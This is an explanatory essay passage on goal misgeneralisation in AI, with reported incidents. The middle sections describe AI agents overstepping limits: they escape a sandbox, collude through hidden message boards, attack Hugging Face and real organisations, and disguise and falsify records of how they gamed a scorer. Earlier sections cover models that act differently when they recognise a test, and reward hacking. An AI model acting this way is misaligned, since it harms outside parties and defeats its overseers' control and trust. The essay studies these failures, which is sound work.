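MacDiarmid and colleagues also tried to repair the models that had learned to cheat, using reinforcement learning from human feedback on conversations like ordinary chats. Afterwards, the models no longer showed misalignment in chat-like tests. But Dubiński and colleagues report that up to 70% of the earlier misalignment remained on some agentic tests, where a model uses tools to carry out a task.

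Models not deliberately trained to misbehave can show a similar gap. *Mind the GAP* (2026) describes models that refuse a request in words but carry out the forbidden action with a tool. When the instructions encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 did this in 211 of the 266 cases (79%) where it refused in words. Instructions that stressed safety greatly reduced the problem, to 1% of refusals for the Claude model tested. Even with these instructions, 219 such cases remained across six models.

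*Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) compared what five models said with what they did on 2,304 prompts, and found that how often a model refused in chat was a poor guide to how safely it used tools. In the worst cases, a model's actions contradicted its words on 66% of the requests it had refused in chat. A small gap between words and actions doesn't prove that a model is safe, because a model that never refuses in chat has no refusals to contradict. The number of forbidden actions a model takes therefore matters more than the size of the gap.

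The extra text in an agent's prompt may be part of the reason. A chat model might receive only a short general instruction and the user's request, while an agent also receives a description of its role, instructions for using tools and details of each tool. *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) found that these additions made models behave less safely and weakened the internal signal that separates harmful requests from harmless ones.

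*Behavior Beyond Text* also found that the refusal signal was weaker in four of the five models when they chose actions. But restoring the signal corrected only a minority of the unsafe actions in four models, mostly by stopping the model from using the tool at all, so something else must also have contributed to the unsafe actions.

These failures look more like inconsistency than a new goal. In a chat without tools, writing a refusal is the same as not helping, so safety training can reward both without distinguishing between them. A model with tools can write a refusal and still help. Writing a refusal is then a proxy for not helping, and a request to an agent is a distinguishing situation. If the chat training was correct, this is close to goal misgeneralisation, although "write a refusal" may be more of a habit than a goal.

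Safety training in chat sometimes carries over to tool use. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reports training models to refuse harmful requests in plain text, with no tools in the training data, then testing whether they would start using a tool for 296 other kinds of harmful request. The rate at which they did so fell by 61.5 percentage points in Mistral-Nemo-12B and 54.8 in Hermes-3, but only 19.6 in Llama-3.1-8B. All three would still use tools for the harmless requests tested. Other models gave less clear results, and the researchers trained each model only once, so the method isn't yet reliable.

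### Teaching a model why

Anthropic has investigated why Claude 4 blackmailed people in some simulated agentic tasks. One hypothesis was that part of its behavioural training had accidentally encouraged blackmail. Another was that the model had generalised badly from some other part of its training.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* reports that showing Claude examples of good behaviour was often not enough. Teaching it to explain why some actions were better than others, or training it on fuller descriptions of its intended character, worked better. Combining these with examples seemed to work best. Adding descriptions of tools to the training data also helped, even when Claude didn't use the tools. This fits the evidence from the mazes that more varied training can prevent a model from relying on the wrong features of a situation.

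Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested how explanations affect later learning. Before fine-tuning, they trained models on invented documents about a Model Spec, a developer's description of how its model should behave. Two models given the same fine-tuning could then end up with different values if they had learned about different Model Specs. The fine-tuning examples fitted both sets of values, so the earlier training determined which set each model adopted. The method also substantially reduced misaligned behaviour in agentic tests.

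Jose and Stastny tested whether such documents could replace an inoculation prompt. They trained Llama on about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model endorsed this view, defended it in debates and approved of its own cheating. But when later training rewarded cheating and the model learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than a model that hadn't been trained on the documents. Its training runs scored 0.37 to 0.55 on a combined measure of misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 without the documents.

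Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened the link between cheating and bad behaviour instead of breaking it. Documents that linked cheating to particular ethical views, which the model had not previously associated with cheating, did affect later training as intended. Adding a new association may be easier than overriding an old one. The model gave the answers the researchers wanted in both cases, so asking it about its beliefs would not have revealed which method had worked.

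Researchers also disagree about how long the benefits last. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes some studies in which the effects of such documents persisted through later reinforcement learning and improved behaviour in new agentic tests. In another study, by Korbak and colleagues, the effects mostly disappeared when the model was trained to reason, and more realistic tests showed no clear improvement.

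### When a model recognises a test

A model may also behave differently because it thinks somebody is testing it. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, studied this with OpenAI in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). The researchers trained OpenAI's models to reason about a written set of rules against deception before acting. They then measured covert actions, such as hiding relevant information, in 26 kinds of test that differed from the training.

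In OpenAI's o3 model, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% after training. This is one of the better examples of intended behaviour carrying over to new situations. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test. The researchers found causal evidence that this awareness reduced covert actions and that its absence increased them. They could not rule out that the training had worked partly by making the models more alert to tests.

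In an example with invented numbers, a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it classifies as real use and 0.5% of those it classifies as tests, and it always classifies real use correctly.

| Share of tests the model recognises | Misbehaviour in tests | Misbehaviour in real use |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| 80% | 2.4% | 10% |
| 99% | 0.6% | 10% |

A developer comparing the last two rows might think a new version was four times as safe, when it had only become better at recognising tests.

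The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that it has become more common for models to distinguish between tests and real use. This makes good test results harder to interpret, but tests remain useful because misbehaviour in a test still reveals something the model can do. Developers can make tests more realistic, compare them with records of real use, and check whether a model behaves differently when it mentions being tested.

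Recognising a test doesn't show that a model is hiding a bad goal. The model might behave well because the test resembles its safety training, just as the recipe model behaved badly when a question mentioned fishing. It might behave worse because it takes an artificial scenario for a story and plays the expected part. A treacherous turn requires the model to behave well to protect a goal it expects to pursue later. The difference in behaviour alone can't show which of these is happening.

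### Keeping to a goal through a long task

Language models working on long tasks may gradually stop following their instructions. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied this goal drift in a simulated investment fund. The model managed the fund's shares with instructions either to maximize profit or to keep the companies' carbon emissions low. Every quarter it received news and emails, some of which pushed it towards the other aim without ordering it to change.

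The researchers measured the share of its budget that the model invested in suitable companies, both with and without this pressure. If the share fell from 80% without the pressure to 60% with it, the drift score was 0.2. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and ran each simulation 20 times.

After 30 quarters, the scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 with a simple instruction to seek profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 with an instruction to reduce emissions. Drift fell sharply in both cases when the instruction added that this was the model's only goal. Some of the original drift may therefore have reflected a reasonable reading of an unclear situation. An employee told to seek profit might also change course after many emails from the fund's owners about emissions.

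A harder version told the models to make profits until the fund reached a certain size, then return to reducing emissions. Even the stronger instruction did not prevent drift in this version. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters of seeking profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought unsuitable shares in 240 runs, even after 64 quarters, but it sometimes failed to sell all its old unsuitable shares. In general, the models were better at buying the right shares than at selling the wrong ones.

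Arike and colleagues tested whether the length of the record caused the drift. When they replaced the profit-seeking period with one piece of text repeated to the same length, the models drifted much less. When they kept the incoming messages but replaced the model's replies with nonsense, drift increased with the number of nonsense replies. This suggests that the models tend to continue the pattern of their earlier behaviour, though most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

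The researchers also asked the models at the end what their goal was. When the test included both a change of goal and outside pressure, GPT-4o mini usually gave an answer that departed from its instructions, so it seems to have been working towards a different goal by then. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never gave such an answer. A model that names the right goal and buys the right shares, but doesn't sell the old ones, is better described as inconsistent than as pursuing a different goal.

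*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Under the original pressure, but with a clearer instruction, GPT-4o mini still drifted, while the newer models showed almost no drift over all 30 quarters. This is good evidence that models have improved at a task that earlier ones failed.

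The improvement was less reliable when a newer model took over from a GPT-4o mini that had drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini without extended reasoning continued in the wrong direction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini with extended reasoning usually identified the right goal but struggled to act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini recovered consistently, and GPT-5 mini did so only when the instructions made clear that it should also reinvest the money in its existing shares, so its earlier failure may have been a misunderstanding. These models date from 2025, and later ones may do better.

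Resisting drift is not always good. Menon and colleagues also built a simulated hospital in which the model had to put insured patients first, while messages and patient deaths pushed it to treat the sickest first. They counted a model as drifting if it treated the sickest first, though many people would prefer that choice. A model that resists drift can also be harder to redirect. When the researchers replaced the instruction to seek profit with one to reduce emissions, Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning consistently failed to adopt the new goal.

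## Failures observed in deployed and internally run AI systems

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose what to change and could repeat the experiments. When a system fails in use, several things have often changed at once, and investigators have to infer the cause from records. The system may have lacked the skill, had a badly chosen objective, found new options or learned the wrong goal. Sometimes the main cause is an ordinary mistake by the people running it.

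### A sepsis model at a new hospital

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. Hundreds of American hospitals used a model from the software company Epic that calculated each patient's risk from their records and alerted staff when it was high. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) checked the model's predictions for 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan.

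Wong and colleagues measured how often a sepsis prediction model gave a higher score to a patient who developed sepsis than to one who didn't. Guessing would achieve 0.5 on this measure. The developer had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but they found 0.63. At the alert threshold they studied, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised an alert for 18% of all patients.

Both the hospital and the method of checking were new. When the researchers also counted scores from the first three hours after sepsis began, the result rose to 0.80. Some of the gap may therefore reflect when the scores were taken, not a difference between hospitals. Either way, this was a capability failure. The model in Michigan was poor at predicting sepsis early enough to help, rather than skilfully pursuing some other goal.

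### An update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked useful alone, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

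OpenAI wanted helpful answers and used approval as a proxy for them. People usually approve of answers that help them, but they may also approve of answers that tell them what they want to hear. The users had not changed, but training now pushed the model towards their approval, which is a case of Goodhart's law. The failure is best described as a mismatch between the specified objective and the intended goal, rather than as goal misgeneralisation, because the reward itself favoured some of the flattery.

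The update did well in OpenAI's usual pre-release tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The user trial was unlikely to reveal the sycophancy because it measured much the same thing that training had rewarded. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway, which it later called the wrong decision.

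### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could attack software. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available. The other was an internal research model trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent is given a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI switched off some of its usual safeguards to see what the models could do, and launched tens of thousands of agents. Each was supposed to work alone, without internet access.

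Instead, about 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI allowed two METR staff and a colleague from Redwood Research to examine the records. According to OpenAI's technical report, published on the same day in August, the agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems between 11 and 13 July and downloaded four private code repositories.

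The trouble began with tasks the agents could not do. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved, and OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed among themselves were from this unsolved group. For many of the unsolved tasks, the flaw named in the task probably gives no way to reach the flag. An agent given such a task could only fail honestly or look for another way to pass.

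The agents knew they were being tested. They had been told to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without using the flaw. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and they concluded that the scorer would check their records to see how they had got the flag. According to METR, OpenAI had not included that check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. Instead, they spent days trying to disguise how they had got them.

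This mistaken belief helps to explain why the agents attacked Hugging Face. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that they had been looking for answers in the company's datasets, and in August OpenAI still described their behaviour as an attempt to find solutions online. METR, however, concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand the scorer. They were looking for records of other ExploitGym runs that might show how it worked.

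METR's evidence includes an analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An AI system read their written reasoning and found that 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. It judged interest in the scorer to be the main motive for about 60% and interest in solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators didn't have time to check these judgements in detail, and the two motives overlap, since an agent might want another agent's records in order to learn about the scorer. But the agents kept going even though they could already produce the flags, which fits a goal of passing the test better than a goal of finding the answers.

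METR found that the agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back. One refused to take part because it considered the attack malicious, and another stopped a plan to email the owner of a dataset because it saw this as manipulating a real person. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

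### What the agents had learned in training

OpenAI reviewed the models' training and found that the training had sometimes rewarded cheating. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a weakness in the set-up, copied the original into its answer and received a positive reward. Another agent had to make a social media post show a particular time, but the interface had no way to set one. The agent gave itself full control of the machine and changed the time.

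Such behaviour became more common during one of the training runs that contributed to the internal model, so the reward was wrong in some of the situations that mattered. The attack is therefore better described as a case of the specified objective differing from the intended goal, not as goal misgeneralisation in the strict sense. OpenAI intended the models to do their tasks within the rules, but its training sometimes rewarded them for getting the right result by any means available.

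The agents also had far more options than usual. OpenAI gave some of them much more time to reason than its public products allow, and agents that reasoned for longer were more likely to join the message board, where they could use each other's discoveries. Hundreds of agents found a way into another company's systems, though a single agent with an impossible task might have made no progress.

The agents' willingness to help each other is harder to classify. Some took risks that could make them fail their own tasks to gather information about the scorer for others. Many of these agents thought they had already lost their chance of passing, which may explain why they accepted the risk but not why they helped. OpenAI believes that the habit came from training in which agents worked together through an official tool. Cooperation that is useful on a shared task becomes harmful when each agent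 is supposed to work alone, so this part of the incident comes closer to goal misgeneralisation. It still doesn't fully fit that description, because training had also occasionally reinforced cooperation through improvised channels.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that people at OpenAI had also missed several warnings or failed to act on them. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected unusual activity, which staff traced to ExploitGym agents using an internal software service as a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 4 July, the agents' traffic crashed the service. OpenAI paused some of its tests, fixed the weakness it had found and resumed on 7 July. By the next day, the agents had a new message board. OpenAI did not link the agents to the attack until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced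 it.

These mistakes explain how the agents got out and why nobody stopped them, but not why they kept trying. In early experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that running the models with the software and general instructions its customers use could reduce their tendency to attack outside systems more than a hundredfold. This is reassuring about ordinary use, but it also means that a model can seem well behaved in one setting and be dangerous in another.

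### Claude on the real internet

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts its first search had missed.

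In each test, Claude had to find a flag on the computers of an invented company. The instructions stated that everything was simulated and that Claude had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that built the tests. The instructions also did not specify which systems Claude could attack.

| Model | What it took its situation to be | What it did |
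|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | The target was a real company, but part of the exercise | Attacked a company with the same name as the invented one, and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A simulation, despite strong signs that it was not | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems |
| Internal research model | A complete copy of the internet, until late in the run | Broke into an unrelated company's systems, then stopped |
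| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Not yet studied closely | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task |

At first, Anthropic regarded the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' goals. This was reasonable, since Claude had been asked to attack something and told that nothing it could reach was real.

But Mythos 5 had good reasons to doubt what it was told. Early on, it reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. Publishing the package required an account, which required an email address, and at one point it tried to get money to pay for a phone number. It assumed that the real systems that installed the package were part of the exercise.

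Anthropic has since withdrawn its first interpretation and said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote. To test those beliefs, researchers restarted the models from points in the original runs and edited the evidence the models saw. Clearer evidence that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention possible harm but barely changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

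The researchers also showed individual pieces of evidence from the run to copies of Mythos 5 that had not seen what came before. These copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. The model could therefore read the evidence correctly, but did not when doing so would have meant giving up the task. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning. It also describes the models as reckless, because they kept working on the task when this could cause harm.

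### Which failure each model shows

Human error started all four incidents, and it was the main cause in the case of Opus 4.7. The model recognised that its target was real but assumed it was part of the exercise, and almost never checked. It went ahead with the attack much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it. Clearer instructions might well have prevented the harm, so the fault lay largely in the specified objective, which was to obtain a flag, with no limits stated.

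The internal model's mistake about where it was looks like a capability failure, because it spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and still reached the wrong answer. It stopped when it later realised the truth. In July, Anthropic took this as a hopeful sign because the model was the newest of the three. But when researchers reran the end of the attack, the model usually carried on, so it may have stopped the first time by luck, as Anthropic now suggests.

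The Mythos 5 case comes closest to goal misgeneralisation. In a properly sealed exercise, "get the flag" and "get the flag without harming anyone" require the same actions, because there is nobody to harm. With an open internet connection, the two goals can require different actions, and Mythos 5 acted as if only the flag mattered. Anthropic had never tested its models on an exercise that gave mixed signs about whether it was real and could not be solved within its limits.

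The diagnosis is uncertain because nobody has shown that the training reward was correct. Anthropic found examples of biased reasoning in training, but they did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that the reward did not directly encourage them. Anthropic could not find a single cause. More training on good behaviour reduced the problem, as more varied training did in the maze experiments.

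Suspecting that they were being tested made models behave better in the earlier experiments, but it may make them behave worse here, because models are supposed to attack in a hacking exercise.

In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 still did so about 30% of the time. The newer models always said first, correctly, that they thought the situation was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about using the result to predict their behaviour in the real world.

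### How far the records can be trusted

None of the original incidents had a control group. To measure the effect of the impossible tasks, researchers would need to run the same agents on solvable tasks in otherwise identical conditions. METR could not run the main model because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the attack. Anthropic's edited reruns come closest to a controlled experiment, and the company changed its mind because of the results.

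The frequency of such failures is also hard to estimate. Seven runs led to Anthropic's four incidents, but dividing seven by the 141,006 runs in the first search where Claude might have got online would not give a useful rate, because in many of those runs Claude had no reason to leave the exercise. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no further incidents of similar severity. Other companies may not have looked for such incidents. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the break-ins themselves.

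The developers also controlled much of what outsiders could see. OpenAI chose the dates that METR investigated, could remove confidential information from METR's report, and limited the report to 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning. METR says the cuts removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. It accepted no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some drafting and editing decisions, but it stands by its findings.

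The investigators had only six days at OpenAI and more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read them. METR noticed that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying, and once failed to make clear that an agent's action was plainly deceptive. METR found no sign that the model had lied, but could not rule this out.

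The records may also be unreliable, because agents had falsified entries in at least 96 of the transcripts. The falsifications that METR found were small and obvious experiments, but a more skilful forgery would be harder to notice.

Most conclusions about motive rest on what the models wrote while they worked. There is some reason to trust this writing in the Hugging Face case, because the agents openly discussed cheating and seemed to think that the scorer would not read their reasoning. But such reasoning can also mislead. When Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of serious recklessness, the monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident because they too accepted the model's argument that it was in a simulation.

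METR has called for independent investigations of the causes of such incidents and thinks these investigations could take weeks or months. According to The Decoder, they would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would work. METR's own investigation of the Hugging Face attack did not cover training. The evidence that OpenAI's models had been rewarded for cheating therefore comes only from OpenAI, which had access to the training records and chose which examples to publish.

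## Whether human evolution is evidence about trained AI

Yudkowsky has long treated human evolution as a warning about AI. Nobody recorded how natural selection shaped humans, just as outsiders can't check how OpenAI trained the models that attacked Hugging Face, but everyone knows what selection produced. His early essay *Thou Art Godshatter* asks why selection, which favours only inclusive fitness, produced brains that would invent condoms. Nobody had an explicit concept of inclusive fitness before the 20th century, and the brain doesn't check whether sex is likely to lead to a child before making it pleasurable.

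Yudkowsky makes the same comparison in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book he wrote with Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), the book argues that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it. One chapter, "You Don't Get What You Train For", explains why such an AI might want the wrong things. The argument from evolution has roughly five steps:

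1. Natural selection favoured genes that raised inclusive fitness.
2. The people it produced wanted other things, such as tasty food, sex and children, which usually went with fitness in the past.
3. New technology, such as contraception, let people have some of those things without the fitness.
4. Training resembles selection, because it keeps whatever changes improve a system's results, regardless of the goals those changes create.
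5. An AI trained for one goal may therefore come to want others, and pursue them when new circumstances separate them from the first.

In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, Soares writes that people came to like tasty food, rather than to want whatever food they think is best for their fitness. Their tastes include odd details, such as enjoying ice cream when it is frozen but not when it has melted. He expects trained minds to care in the same way about "a bunch of correlates of the training signal".

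In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares distinguishes two claims that people often confuse. The modest claim is that humans don't try to maximise their fitness and regularly give some of it up for other things. To test this, he imagines an offer to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a mechanism that is better at finding safe places with plenty of food. He would refuse, though someone who cared only about fitness would accept. The stronger claim is that if an AI cared about goodness only in the way people care about fitness, the future would not be very good. Most critics accept something like the modest claim and dispute what it implies about AI.

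### Whether people moved to a new environment or grew up in it

The AI researcher Quintin Pope argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that humans are not an example of a trained system failing in a new environment. Nobody trained a group of people on the savannah and then moved them to a city. Each person learns throughout life, from rewards and from errors in the brain's predictions. Ancient foragers and modern office workers therefore come from different "training runs", and any differences in their behavior show only that the same kind of learner learns different things from different experiences.

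On this view, genes correspond to the reward function and other settings that developers choose before training, and a person's life corresponds to the training itself. A child learns to want ice cream by tasting it and enjoying it. Natural selection could not have discouraged this in advance, because our ancestors had no ice cream, but a developer who noticed an AI learning something similar could change the reward.

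Pope seems right that most of the human evidence doesn't match the CoinRun experiment, in which the same trained agent was tested on a new kind of level. But the human case still illustrates another failure, in which a new learner learns the wrong thing from a reward that worked in a different environment. This would happen with the thirst penalty if Singh's agents did their learning in a world where food was far from water. Developers face the same risk when they reuse a reward function for a new model or a new kind of task.

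Some people do meet a new technology after their desires have largely formed, such as a woman who was 25 when the contraceptive pill arrived. Her situation is closer to the CoinRun case, although she kept learning from her new circumstances, while the CoinRun agent had stopped learning before its test.

Pope's objection may also be less reassuring than it seems. If people's values depend heavily on the details of their upbringing, an AI's values may depend as heavily on the details of its training, which developers keep changing as they build more capable systems. Whether this is dangerous depends on how well developers can predict and control the results.

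### How directly selection and training shape a goal

Pope thinks developers have far more control than selection did. Selection can only adjust the genes that build a brain, and it cannot intervene during the billions of learning steps the brain takes before selection's next step. Pope argues that to repeat the conditions that produced humans, developers would have to build an inner learner whose objective did not include human values, give it about a billion times as much optimising power as the outer process, and leave it unsupervised.

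He compares this to a car company that is run by "insane space clowns" and so fits its cars with landmines instead of hubcaps. The cars sometimes explode, but other manufacturers can learn almost nothing from that, since none of them would fit landmines.

AI developers usually train a network by gradient descent, which calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the result, then adjusts all the weights. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, a response to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that this process is more like breeding animals than like natural selection. A breeder decides where the animals live and which ones reproduce, much as developers choose a model's training data and what to reward.

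The essay's main example is the dog. Over about ten thousand years with people, dogs have developed strong hormonal responses to human faces and lower stress hormone levels than wolves. Many breeds hardly ever attack people unprompted, and most exceptions were bred for aggression. The essay doesn't conclude that a superintelligent dog would be safe, since the dog might care so much about having a loving owner that it replaced humanity with something better suited to the role.

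Breeding can also produce unpleasant surprises. Zack Davis describes two in *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist about the evolution argument. When experimenters selected insects for living in smaller groups, the insects ate each other's larvae instead of having fewer young. When breeders selected the chickens that laid the most eggs in a coop, they got aggressive birds that made their neighbours lay less.

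The pessimist takes these cases as proof that selecting for something doesn't reliably produce it. The optimist replies that the breeders hadn't thought carefully about what they were selecting for. The optimist explains the chickens better, because the breeders selected birds that laid more than their neighbours, and bullying is one way to do that. The objective was badly chosen, like the one that led ChatGPT to flatter its users. But such mistakes are easier to spot afterwards than beforehand.

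Another difference is that a language model can already understand the goal its developers want to give it. Selection could not make brains aim at the concept of inclusive fitness, because nobody had that concept. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* notes that a current model can explain inclusive fitness very well and can also represent ideas about human welfare. For a fair comparison, selection would have had to act on brains that already understood fitness and favour the ones that aimed at it. Since that never happened, people's indifference to fitness is weak evidence about whether training can get a system to care about a concept it already has.

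One reply is that our ancestors did have a concept close to fitness, since they knew what grandchildren were. A person who planned everything around having as many grandchildren as possible would have come much closer to maximising fitness than one who just enjoyed food and sex. Yet selection produced people who often want grandchildren but also want many other things. The lack of a concept therefore can't fully explain why people don't aim to maximise fitness.

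Understanding a goal is also different from having it. The book's online supplement *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* points out that a model can predict what a drunk person will say without becoming drunk. Similarly, it can learn to predict friendly people without becoming friendly. The breeding essay agrees that a concept may be unconnected to a model's motives, but argues that suitable training can connect them, at least to a large extent. Experiments with language models give some support to both sides. Fine-tuning on a few hundred or a few thousand examples can change a model's behavior across many subjects, for better or worse.

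### Whether fitness was ever the target

Some critics reject the first step of the argument. Suppose a breeder of moths lets only the pale ones reproduce. Genes for paleness then have the highest fitness, because fitness measures how well genes spread. But the breeder was selecting for paleness, and it would be odd to say that she was selecting for fitness.

The arithmetic is the same if birds do the selecting. When soot blackened English cities, birds found pale moths more easily, and dark moths became common until the air grew cleaner. As with the thick coat, the fittest trait depended on the surroundings.

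On this view, selection shaped humans to find food, form alliances, have sex and look after their children, rather than to maximise fitness, and they still want to do these things. The optimist in Davis's dialogue says that, described this way, evolution looks much more like "We train for X and get X". Human evolution might even be weak evidence that trained goals survive a change of circumstances.

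The same critics doubt that contraception broke a link between desire and reproduction. People limited their families long before modern contraception, sometimes by neglecting or killing infants. Foragers, for whom children are a burden, tend to have smaller families than farmers, for whom children are useful workers. A couple in a modern city who stop at two children may be weighing the burden of a third much as foragers did. The Swedish records suggest that such decisions no longer maximise the number of descendants, but they don't show that the underlying desires have changed.

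A commenter on another essay gave a good reply to this kind of objection. If you define the goal of a search as whatever it finds, no search can fail. By that standard, the mouse that always runs to the corner succeeds, even though its designers wanted it to find the cheese.

"Caring for children" and "leaving descendants" both describe much of what selection favoured in the past, and neither was the intended goal, because selection has no intentions. AI developers do have a goal in mind before training starts, and a trained system can fail to share it, however well its behaviour fits some other description of what the training rewarded. The objection therefore corrects the claim about evolution but does not remove the worry about AI.

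Soares accepts that evolution can't want anything, but this doesn't reassure him, because people wouldn't care much even if evolution could tell them to stick to spreading their genes. He thinks an AI might likewise see human wishes as too incoherent to count as clear goals, and might not care about them anyway.

He also asks parents whether they would object if their children could leave their biological bodies, and their genomes, for computer hardware. He argues that if the parents still loved their children and thought little of value had been lost, they never cared about genes. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* objects that fitness concerns the spread of traits, not of DNA molecules. Otherwise animals would fill their cells with spare copies of their genomes, which would take few resources. By this standard, children who kept their inherited traits in a computer might still count towards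 their parents' fitness. But few parents love their children as a means of spreading traits either, so Soares's modest claim still holds.

The objection suggests that goals may be easier to predict than the book implies. According to *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critical review by the AI company Mechanize, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people's love of ice cream and the peacock's tail would have been hard to foresee, and that AI's behaviour will be similarly hard to predict. Davis's optimist replies that aliens who studied our ancestors could have predicted that people with advanced technology would care about sex, sugar and fun, not gene frequencies. The pessimist agrees that sensible aliens could have predicted this, but doubts that humans can predict AI's behaviour equally well.

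People who disagree about whether human evolution is evidence about trained AI are partly talking about different levels of detail. An observer of human evolution could probably have predicted a taste for sweet and fatty food, but not a preference for eating it frozen. Developers may need only a broad prediction to know when a system could become dangerous. They would need much more detail to be confident that a powerful system's goals left room for everything people value.

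### Whether human numbers count as success

Jacob Cannell argues in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* that human evolution is an example of alignment succeeding. He estimates that humans are more than 10,000 times as successful as a typical species of great ape, measured by something like the number of copies of their genes. He adds that if intelligence usually led a species to stop reproducing, we might expect to find the ruins of extinct civilisations built by dinosaurs or elephants, but we have found none.

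Cannell admits that this evidence is biased, because people would not be here to discuss the question if human intelligence had led to extinction. He argues that the outcome is what matters, and that human desires have produced an enormous number of humans. He doesn't claim that people consciously aim at fitness, although he thinks some do.

Commenters on his essay replied that selection favours genes that become more common relative to other genes in the same population, whether or not they make the species numerous. A gene can therefore spread while making the population shrink. Suppose some animals carry a gene that gives them 5% more surviving offspring than the others, but each copy of the gene also makes life slightly harder for everyone. When no animal has the gene, each leaves an average of 1.1 surviving offspring, and the population grows. As the gene spreads, the average for animals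 without it falls towards 0.9.

Carriers of the gene leave more surviving offspring than the rest at every stage, so eventually every animal has it. Each then leaves an average of 0.945 surviving offspring (5% more than 0.9), and the population shrinks towards extinction. Selection has worked as usual, although the result is a disaster by Cannell's measure. Population size therefore doesn't show how well people serve the process that produced them. Many people know they could have more children and choose not to.

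Cannell answered that the exact measure doesn't matter, since humans have not failed by any reasonable one. He also pointed out that groups and species compete, which can work against genes that harm everyone. The commenters thought this effect was much weaker than that of competition between genes within a population.

One commenter suggested measuring a species' success by its total body mass, and noted that only cattle then do better than humans. Cattle are so numerous because people want to eat them, so their success is almost no evidence of what cattle want or how they would behave if they had more power.

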